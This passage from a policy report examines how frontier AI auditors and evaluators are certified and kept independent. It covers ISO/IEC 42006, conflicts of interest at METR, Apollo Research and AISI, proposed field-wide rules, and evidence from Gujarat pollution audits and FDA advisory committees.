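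The interviewees also described how certification can come too early. They broadly agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that a team should share these skills. They did not agree on how to apply the skills or how much of each an auditor needs. Without that agreement, certifiers can each test different things, and buyers who cannot judge an auditor may not be able to judge a certificate either.

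Experienced auditors may also see no reason to sit an exam. If they skip it, most certificate holders will be newcomers, and buyers could come to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience.

Auditors' skills also go out of date. One interviewee thought the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. On that estimate, an auditor who qualified by testing chatbots would have learned about a fifth of the methods needed to test agents.

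Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different skills, such as technical testing, risk management and law. They point to toxicologists, who must renew their registration every five years. Separate certificates would suit teams, since each member could prove one skill. But five years between renewals is far too long for frontier testing.

Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that their interviewees' interests may conflict. Interviews can show what practitioners expect from certification, but not whether certified auditors find more faults.

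### How accreditation works under ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation already has a detailed rulebook for one narrow kind of audit. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, is an international standard for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. It adds to general rules that already apply to certifiers of other management systems. The process has three steps:

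1. An accreditation body, such as UKAS, checks a certifying body against the standard.
2. The certifying body audits a company against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the policies and processes a company uses to manage its AI.
3. If the company passes, it receives a certificate for its management system.

ISO/IEC requires each auditor to have, at minimum, a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. They must also have spent at least ten days on audits, or taken part in three management system audits, within the past five years and under a more experienced auditor's supervision.

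Helen, who designed safety tests at a frontier developer, could probably meet these conditions within a year by taking the course and joining some supervised audits. Ruth, the IT auditor who has never tested a language model, has plenty of audit experience but would need a year of AI-related work. ISO/IEC 42006 is therefore more open to people like Helen than ISACA's certificate, which is closed to her.

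The standard also requires every auditor to understand basic AI concepts and the client's industry. The team can divide the other required subjects, such as machine learning, bias and risk assessment, among its members. The people who review audit reports and hear appeals must meet the same experience requirements as the auditors.

A new field has few experienced auditors to lead teams or supervise recruits. ISO/IEC therefore allows experience of auditing information security to count in place of experience of auditing AI management during a transition period, which can last until the end of 2027. This lets certifying bodies start work, but some of the first team leaders may know much more about protecting data than about AI.

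To keep certifiers impartial, ISO/IEC forbids them to advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not do a client's internal audits either, even under another name. An auditor may point out that a company's incident reports are weak but may not recommend a specific way to fix them, because the certifier would later have to judge its own advice. Auditors may still teach public courses if they use only generic, publicly available information.

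The standard also requires the certifier to ask the client, before the audit, whether any relevant information is too sensitive to show. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that information, it must refuse to start until the client arranges access.

#### What a management audit leaves out

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about how a company is run. Auditors can check whether someone is responsible for assessing risks and whether the company keeps records of its decisions. They do not have to find out what a model can do, and ISO/IEC's list of what they must know does not include how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

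Suppose a developer's policy requires a test, before every release, of whether the model can hack into computer systems. The auditor finds the policy, the test report and a manager's signature, and passes the company. But the developer's staff stopped each run after a day, and the model needed nearly two days to break in. Although the records are complete and accurate, the model is more dangerous than the test results indicate. Only someone who examined the test's design or ran a better test would have noticed.

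Even as a check on management, the audit may be shallow. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees complained that a company could meet some ISO/IEC 42001 criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount, and count as equally compliant either way. ISO/IEC 42006 can make auditors better qualified and more impartial, but it doesn't change the criteria they apply.

ISO/IEC also requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. A frontier developer could therefore cite its certificate to support a claim about its governance, but could not use it as a safety mark for a model.

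### Whether certification should wait for standards

The argument for waiting is that a poor standard can be worse than none. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires audits that compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Several people interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought this measure a poor guide to the risks because it ignores accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to score well on it. Once a law or certificate adopts such a measure, auditors have a reason to master it, and their clients have a reason not to pay for further checks. Critics of California's plans for AI auditors have similarly objected to certification before standards exist.

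The argument against waiting is that firms already sell audits. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and noted that many firms offering AI assurance in Britain also develop AI. BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if people share its concern, but there is a good economic reason to take the problem seriously. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, sellers of good cars may leave the market because nobody will pay what their cars are worth.

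The same could happen to audits. Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor £200,000 and is worth £300,000 to the buyer, while a shallow one is worth £50,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value. Now suppose that 80% of thorough firms and 30% of shallow ones can get a certificate, the same pass rates as the weak exam in the previous section.

| | Most a buyer would pay without certificates | Most a buyer would pay a certified firm |
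|---|---|---|
| Half the firms are thorough | £175,000 | £232,000 |
| One firm in ten is thorough | £75,000 | £107,000 |

If half the firms are thorough, the certificate makes thorough audits profitable, because buyers will pay certified firms more than the £200,000 a thorough audit costs. If only one firm in ten is thorough, buyers won't pay even certified firms enough to cover that cost, so thorough firms still lose money. An imperfect certificate is therefore more likely to help in an established field, such as checking a company's data protection, than in frontier testing, where few firms have the skills.

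The example assumes that buyers know how unreliable the certificate is. If they believed that every certified firm was thorough, they would pay up to £300,000, and in the one-in-ten case 77% of the firms they paid would do shallow work. Certifying too early is most harmful when it gives buyers this false confidence.

Certifiers could limit each certificate to one task, make it expire soon and publish how holders perform on realistic audits. None of this requires experts to agree on a single standard for the whole field. Waiting for complete agreement is also a poor option, because methods for testing frontier models may always change too quickly for experts to reach it.

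Akerlof also assumes that buyers want quality. A developer that pays for its own audit may prefer a lenient one, and it probably knows the few frontier evaluators well enough to choose a lenient auditor. The officials and members of the public who rely on the report are then the ones who cannot tell a good audit from a bad one. A certificate of competence could help them recognise an unqualified auditor, but not a skilled one who was lenient with the client.

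## How AI evaluation groups handle their own conflicts of interest

Rules on conflicts of interest are meant to prevent that kind of leniency, but they are hard to apply in such a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed AI auditors, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked on nuclear plants, added that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with company staff during their careers.

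### The ties that arise

- Fees. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for the evaluators it places inside the company, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its tools to other companies.
- Free access to models. Developers charge customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, but several give METR large numbers of tokens for nothing.
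- Shares kept from earlier jobs. Helen, the hypothetical safety researcher, still has hers.
- Hopes of a future job. An evaluator may not want to offend a company that could later hire them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with developers for the same researchers, while developers' pay is "skyrocketing".
- Donors with a stake in a developer. Someone who has invested in an AI company may also fund the group that tests its models.
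- Friendships and shared offices. METR has disclosed that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees.
- Help in building the thing under test. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. When METR assesses one of those companies, it may be judging its own idea.

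Some ties could bias an evaluator against the developer. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), several of METR's main donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Donors who think AI could be catastrophic may be more willing to fund a group that keeps finding dangers, and rules about company money don't address this incentive.

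### Money and shareholdings

METR describes its conflict-of-interest rules on its website, and Apollo Research published its own in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Britain's AISI is part of a government department, so its civil servants follow the general civil service rules.

| | METR | Apollo Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Usually the party that commissions the work, at market rates | The British government |
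| Money it refuses | Payment from AI companies, and donations from frontier developers' employees | Fees that depend on the result, and separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Not applicable |
| Staff who own shares in a developer | METR reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | They stay out of evaluations of that company | They report relevant holdings and follow instructions to keep, sell or manage them |

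METR's rule on donations used to be looser. In an earlier appeal for funds, Barnes was willing to accept gifts from developers' employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The present ban removes an obvious tie but does not cover investors. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and co-founder of another supporter, Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. There is no sign that either man has influenced METR's findings, but both have had more at stake in a developer's success than most of its employees.

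Few groups could copy METR's refusal of company money, because without donors like METR's they would have to charge someone for their work or close. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. Its ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report, and its ban on side grants stops the developer from disguising that bonus as a grant. Even without any such agreement, evaluators may want to please the developer in the hope of another contract next year, and neither rule addresses this.

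Apollo's rule on shares would stop Helen from evaluating her former employer but let her evaluate its rivals, although her shares give her a stake in those results too. METR's approach is more flexible. It told NPR that its new conflict policy balances "required skills and potential bias", so it might let Helen join a team that could not do the evaluation without her. This keeps more experts available, but readers have to trust METR to weigh the two well.

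AISI does not depend on fees or donors. Civil service rules also partly address the problem of future jobs, because officials may need approval to join a company they have dealt with. However, the government has its own interests. DSIT, the department that runs AISI, signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that covered the use of their AI in public services. The agreement with OpenAI also discussed investment in British data centres. A harsh finding about either company could embarrass ministers, even if no one at AISI owns shares in it.

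### Who can hold back a finding

A developer that cannot influence evaluators' conclusions may still be able to stop them from publishing. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* therefore warns readers not to regard that work as an audit.

By spring 2026 METR could publish more, but Anthropic could still block publication. The case is described in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but not that Anthropic's evidence supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the most sceptical answer available on the crucial question was a less than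 50% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher. METR also found that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

Anthropic could remove sensitive details from METR's review or veto it entirely, but did neither. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared. This made the veto much less dangerous than one over work that nobody knows about.

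In October Anthropic gave up its veto over what the METR team working inside the company publishes. It can still ask for cuts in narrow categories, such as customer data, but METR can describe what kind of material was cut and whether it agrees with the cuts. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Groups at the middle level can publish without approval, while those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. A group at the lowest level may also hope to move up, which would give it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

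Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, has a different weakness. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer said that managers had skipped a safety test, no record of the decision existed, and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

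AISI announced in 2024 that it would publish a selection of its results and leave out proprietary and security-sensitive information. It will sometimes publish bad news, as it did in its report on the July 2026 hacking test, which was unflattering to both Anthropic's model and AISI itself, but outsiders cannot tell what it has left unpublished.

### Why access can bias an evaluator as money does

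An evaluator that charges developers nothing still depends on them for access. Without it, the evaluator cannot test unreleased models or read internal records, and will find it harder to attract researchers who want to do that work. A developer can withdraw access without breaking a contract by inviting a different evaluator next time. Access therefore creates the same conflict of interest as a fee from a client the evaluator wants to keep.

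METR has acknowledged that its work with unpublished models and its free computing encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. Saurous had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since the admission weakens confidence in METR's own reports.

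Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic California Assembly member who worked on the state's new auditor laws, has heard similar things. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she recalls evaluators telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they avoid saying as a result. Her account is second-hand and names nobody, and neither she nor Saurous pointed to a finding that an evaluator had softened. Their remarks are good evidence that evaluators feel pressure, but they don't show how often evaluators give in to it.

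Evaluation groups can depend heavily on individual developers for access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. If these five developers supplied equal shares of its access, each would account for 20%, which is above the 10% or 15% of fees from one client that often causes concern in financial auditing.

Developers can also weaken a test without refusing it. SecureBio disclosed that it had been promised five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release. It got four and had to test less than it had planned. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

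Access to people matters as much as access to models. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for choosing which employees Apollo Research may interview. The magazine has its own conflict of interest because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms the arrangement. Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, but either way, employees who read about the case might well say less.

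Groups that depend less on developers are freer to criticise them but usually have less inside access. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the non-profit Redwood Research, writes that his group depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing those relationships would be disappointing but would not threaten its survival.

Shlegeris also discusses whether to give a company a bad score when it withholds evidence. A bad score would remove the advantage of hiding a problem. But the score would no longer be the evaluator's best estimate of the risk, and people who know more could dismiss it. When AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices, marked Google down on security partly for disclosing so little, some Google DeepMind staff found the rating less credible.

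The shortage of evaluators gives them a little power. A developer that has pledged to hire an outside auditor would have to explain its second choice if it drove away the best-known groups. Evaluators could use that power better if they agreed in advance on which terms to refuse.

### The rules proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed replacing each group's private conflict-of-interest policy with rules for the whole field. Their proposals would work much better against some conflicts than others.

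| Proposal | Tie or pressure it targets | What could get past it | Whom it would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure of financial relationships | Fees, shares and donations | Friendships, and hopes of a job | Nobody |
| Standard terms for every audit | Developers shopping for a favourable auditor | A choice among auditors who all accept the terms but differ in strictness | Groups that can work only on special terms |
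| Cooling-off periods in both directions | Loyalty to an old employer and hopes of a new one | Shares, and jobs that start after the period ends | People who recently left a developer |
| Payment that depends less on the developer | Fear of losing fees | Fear of losing access | Nobody, if someone else will pay |
| An "auditor of auditors" | Any conflict that leaves traces in an audit | Leniency that looks like honest judgement | Auditors who lose their accreditation |

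Disclosure is the easiest of these measures. The public learned how short SecureBio's test had been because SecureBio disclosed it under AEF-1. By contrast, Anthropic's and Accenture's press releases about their evaluation work did not address their other business relationship, according to NPR. A compulsory rule would have required them to disclose it. But disclosure leaves the hardest part to readers, who may learn that an evaluator has a close friend at the company and still not know how far to discount the report.

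The number of people a cooling-off period excludes depends on how widely it applies. Suppose 60 people can lead a frontier test, and 40 of them left one of five developers within the past year, eight from each. Barring them only from auditing their old employer leaves 52 candidates for any one audit, while barring them from auditing any developer leaves 20. A permanent ban would have kept out Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR.

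A rule against moving from auditor to developer disqualifies nobody at first, but it may later deter young researchers from taking a job that would delay their move to a much better-paid one. This matters because evaluators already struggle to recruit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR could not hire enough researchers despite its successful fundraising, and that it worries the number of people who can evaluate models independently is growing too slowly.

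Brundage and colleagues list quickly increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges. In the meantime, a joint team like those they suggest could let Helen advise on one technical question while someone without shares wrote the conclusions. This would not help if only she understood the question, because the others would have to accept her answer.

The proposed "auditor of auditors" is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The board inspects audit firms' work and can punish them, and a government agency approves its standards. A similar body for AI could re-examine a sample of audits each year and ask why an evaluator had dropped a test or softened a sentence.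 None of the other proposals would look for leniency in the audits themselves. But the inspectors would need the same rare skills as the auditors, so many of them would share the auditors' former employers and friends.

Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could all gain if governments required accredited audits. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend. It is a weaker reason to doubt the paper's rules on independence, which would restrict their own organisations.

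### The researchers' letter of September 2026

Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September 2026 urging developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who meaningfully disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer give several groups of evaluators the same access as its own safety staff. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

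Full editorial control would rule out vetoes like the one Anthropic held in the spring, but evaluators could still censor themselves, which is the problem Saurous and Bauer-Kahan describe.

Admitting several groups guards against self-censorship better than admitting one, because an evaluator who keeps quiet about a fault risks embarrassment if another group reports it. Suppose each group has a 30% chance of missing or playing down a serious fault. If three groups work independently, the chance that all of them do so is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they share donors, offices and friends, the chance could be much closer to 30%. The developer could also drop the most critical group and still have two left, unless it were required to keep all three for a fixed term.

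None of these demands would disqualify Helen if she disclosed her shares and her team limited their influence. The demand for equal access would be more restrictive in practice. Developers would want to vet everyone who received that level of access, and small groups might not have enough people who could pass.

### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, sees outside assessment as a supplement to developers' own safety work, not a replacement. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring fresh methods and specialist knowledge. It says developers bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

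There are practical reasons to let developers choose. Repeating every test takes a lot of time and computing power, and the results may still differ because models do not always give the same answer twice. A light check may be enough for a model that is far from any dangerous ability. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do rigorous, secure assessments, and that their results are hard to compare without common technical standards.

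But timing and depth are what evaluators hope to get from a developer, so leaving both to the developer preserves the pressure that Saurous described. The Forum lists independence of judgement among the marks of a good assessment, and an evaluator can judge more independently if it knows before it starts that a critical report won't shorten its next visit. A developer could promise a fixed number of days for each major release, whatever the last report said, and still decide how to test minor updates.

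The Forum's most useful contribution to the debate on conflicts of interest is to divide outside assessors' work into three functions: confirming the developer's own results, testing the model by their own methods, and supplying extra expertise and staff. Developers benefit from all three, but the public needs independence mainly in the first two, because those are the ones a company can cite as outside support for its safety claims.

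Reviewing a developer's test design can create a conflict of interest. The Forum says these reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design, but a reviewer who suggests changes then will later be judging tests they helped create. ISO/IEC 42006 avoids this by forbidding certifiers to advise their clients. A similar rule for frontier evaluators would deprive developers of some of the evaluators' best advice. Developers could keep that advice by having one group help with the design and another judge the result, although this would require two groups from a field of only a few dozen.

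Helen could immediately provide extra expertise to her old employer without selling her shares, as long as the company did not present her work as an independent check.

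## Conflict rules tested on pollution auditors in India and drug advisers in the United States

Nobody appears to have tested whether these conflict-of-interest rules make AI evaluators more honest, but researchers have studied similar rules in two older fields. Economists in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has worked under stricter and looser limits on advisers with ties to drug companies. Gujarat provides better evidence of the possible benefits of removing a conflict, and the FDA provides better evidence of the possible drawbacks.

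### How factories in Gujarat hired their auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to send a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reported the results to the factory and the Board (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

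The scheme's written rules included many safeguards. Each team of four needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the Board recertified teams every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

The audits were still unreliable. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged the low price probably skipped some measurements. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, which gave auditors a reason to become known for leniency. The Board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

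### What the experiment changed

Duflo and her three co-authors ran the experiment with the Board. The sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
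- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

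Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups again.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading in that range made a plant appear to comply without being suspiciously low.

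The new rules removed most of the false reporting. The approximate figures for all the pollutants together are:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported fewer plants as compliant where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. This matters for vetting auditors because the same certified firms reported more or less honestly depending on who hired, paid and checked them.

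Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern, because the worst polluters risked the most from an honest report. The Board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

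The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of breaking the limits. They put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, its benefits at $7,300.

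### Which of the four changes worked

The researchers introduced the changes together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pool, the repeat readings or the bonus.

There is weaker evidence about two of the changes, the accuracy bonus and the colleges' checks on auditors' work. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. The researchers did not randomise either change separately, so something else could explain these patterns.

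Duflo and colleagues also doubt that any of the changes would work alone. If a pool pays the auditor but the factory still chooses the auditor, it can choose a lenient one. If the regulator assigns the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the factory can offer a bribe. Checks alone are weak too, because a lenient auditor would still win more work from factories.

### Paying AI evaluators from a common pool

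Jefferson Public Radio reports a similar proposal for AI. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, so developers no longer pay them directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to the station.

Siegel-Singh compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Research on ratings gives the comparison some support. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

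The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that auditors skew their reports in favor of clients who hire and pay them. It is much weaker evidence for a pool alone, because a developer that could still choose its evaluator would have the same power over it that a factory had over its auditor under the old rules. Copying the Gujarat design would require an independent body to assign the evaluators.

Assigning auditors at random is harder in AI because there may be few suitable ones. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to take the same standard measurements. By contrast, perhaps only three groups in the world could run a particular biology test well, and one of them might have helped the developer design its safeguards. The body could still draw at random among the suitable groups, but sometimes there would be only one or two.

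Repeat checks would work for some parts of an AI audit. A second evaluator could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, with the same time limit and budget, and compare results. Repeating an interview with a nervous employee, or a judgement about whether a company's safety argument is sound, would be much harder. A bonus for matching the second evaluator's results could also reward two groups for using the same flawed method.

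With a pool, evaluators would still depend on developers for access, a pressure that METR feels even though it doesn't take their money. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. A company that dislikes the findings can also stop contributing to a voluntary pool. Compulsory audits would help with both problems, and Anthropic has called for requiring developers of models that pose catastrophic risks to submit their findings to independent evaluation.

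The size of the fee also matters, because evaluators would have a reason to cut corners if an AI pool paid too little. The pool in Gujarat paid nearly twice the 24,000 rupees that plants under the old rules reported paying on average. The total need not be large by the AI industry's standards. As a hypothetical example, if five developers each needed four audits a year at $1 million per audit, the pool would need $20 million a year, or $4 million from each developer.

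Better reports might also change little unless somebody acts on them. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the regulator already punished severe violations. A developer that faces no penalty for failing an audit has less reason to respond, though it may still want to protect its reputation.

### How the FDA manages advisers' conflicts

The Gujarat experiment involved fairly routine measurements, so a plant lost little if it had to accept a different auditor. Experts on a rare cancer are much harder to replace, and many have worked for the companies that make the drugs.

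The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, whose members discuss and often vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug. The agency makes the final decision. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains how the FDA checks members for conflicts of interest. Before a meeting, members disclose their own relevant investments, grants and contracts, and those of their spouses and dependent children. Federal law generally bars them from taking part if the meeting could affect those interests.

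A committee member with a conflict can recuse themselves, or the FDA can grant a waiver. It can do so if the committee's need for the member outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work. The FDA must publish the details of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

In January 2025, for example, an FDA advisory committee considered an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing companies. The FDA granted a waiver because it needed the member's expertise and the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

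In 2007, Congress capped the number of waivers the agency could issue each year and allowed them only when a committee needed a member's essential expertise. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

### Whether advisers' ties predicted their votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covered 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members and advisers were recused in only 1% of their appearances. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had pressed the FDA for fuller disclosure.

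At the 76 meetings where votes on specific drugs could be analysed, removing every adviser with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 and more favourable at eight. Many votes were unanimous in the drug's favour, which explains part of this difference, because removing anyone from a 10–0 vote shrinks the margin. Removing the advisers with conflicts would not have changed the outcome of any vote.

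Financial ties can still decide a close vote. In 2005, outside the study's period, a committee voted on three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the paid advisers' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

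*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This was enough to separate members who had ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors.

| Study | Adviser's tie | Support for the drug, compared with advisers without such ties |
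|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | The drug's maker | 0.74 times as likely, but based on only 11 meetings and compatible with no effect |
| Lurie and colleagues | A competitor | 1.20 times as likely |
| Lurie and colleagues | Either | 1.10 times as likely |
| Pham-Kanter | The maker only | Odds 1.49 times as high |
| Pham-Kanter | The maker and its competitors | Odds 1.16 times as high, compatible with no effect |
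| Pham-Kanter | A seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | Odds 4.97 times as high |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an adviser with no ties has a 60% chance of supporting a drug, the odds are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 1.49 raises the chance to about 69%, and multiplying them by 4.97 raises it to about 88%.

These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company is likely to fill its advisory board with experts who already think well of its drugs, and those experts might have voted the same way without being paid. Either way, an agency that wants a neutral panel has reason to worry about members who work with only one company.

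*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Quarterly, 2014) notes that two earlier studies found no significant link between financial ties and votes. Pham-Kanter's larger sample probably explains why the paper's results differ. The paper also reports that members who took speaking or similar fees from both a drug's maker and its competitors were less likely to support the drug than members with no ties.

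### What it cost to exclude people

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, reached a less worrying conclusion about money. Committee members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted votes better than money did.

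Cooper and Golec also report that after Congress in effect excluded committee members with conflicting industry ties, the average expertise of members fell sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval. But the study compares periods before and after a change in the law, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

Cooper and Golec had earlier found that committees with conflicted members were more likely to agree with the FDA's eventual decisions, according to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015). This is weak evidence that those committees were right, since the agency considers their advice when it decides.

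Conflict-of-interest rules can deprive a committee of the expert it most needs. In September 2005, advisers considered whether a diabetes drug called muraglitazar could harm the heart. The panel had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict, according to Lurie and colleagues. The panel backed the drug, but its makers abandoned it the next year after other researchers found signs of heart risk. A cardiologist might have spotted the danger.

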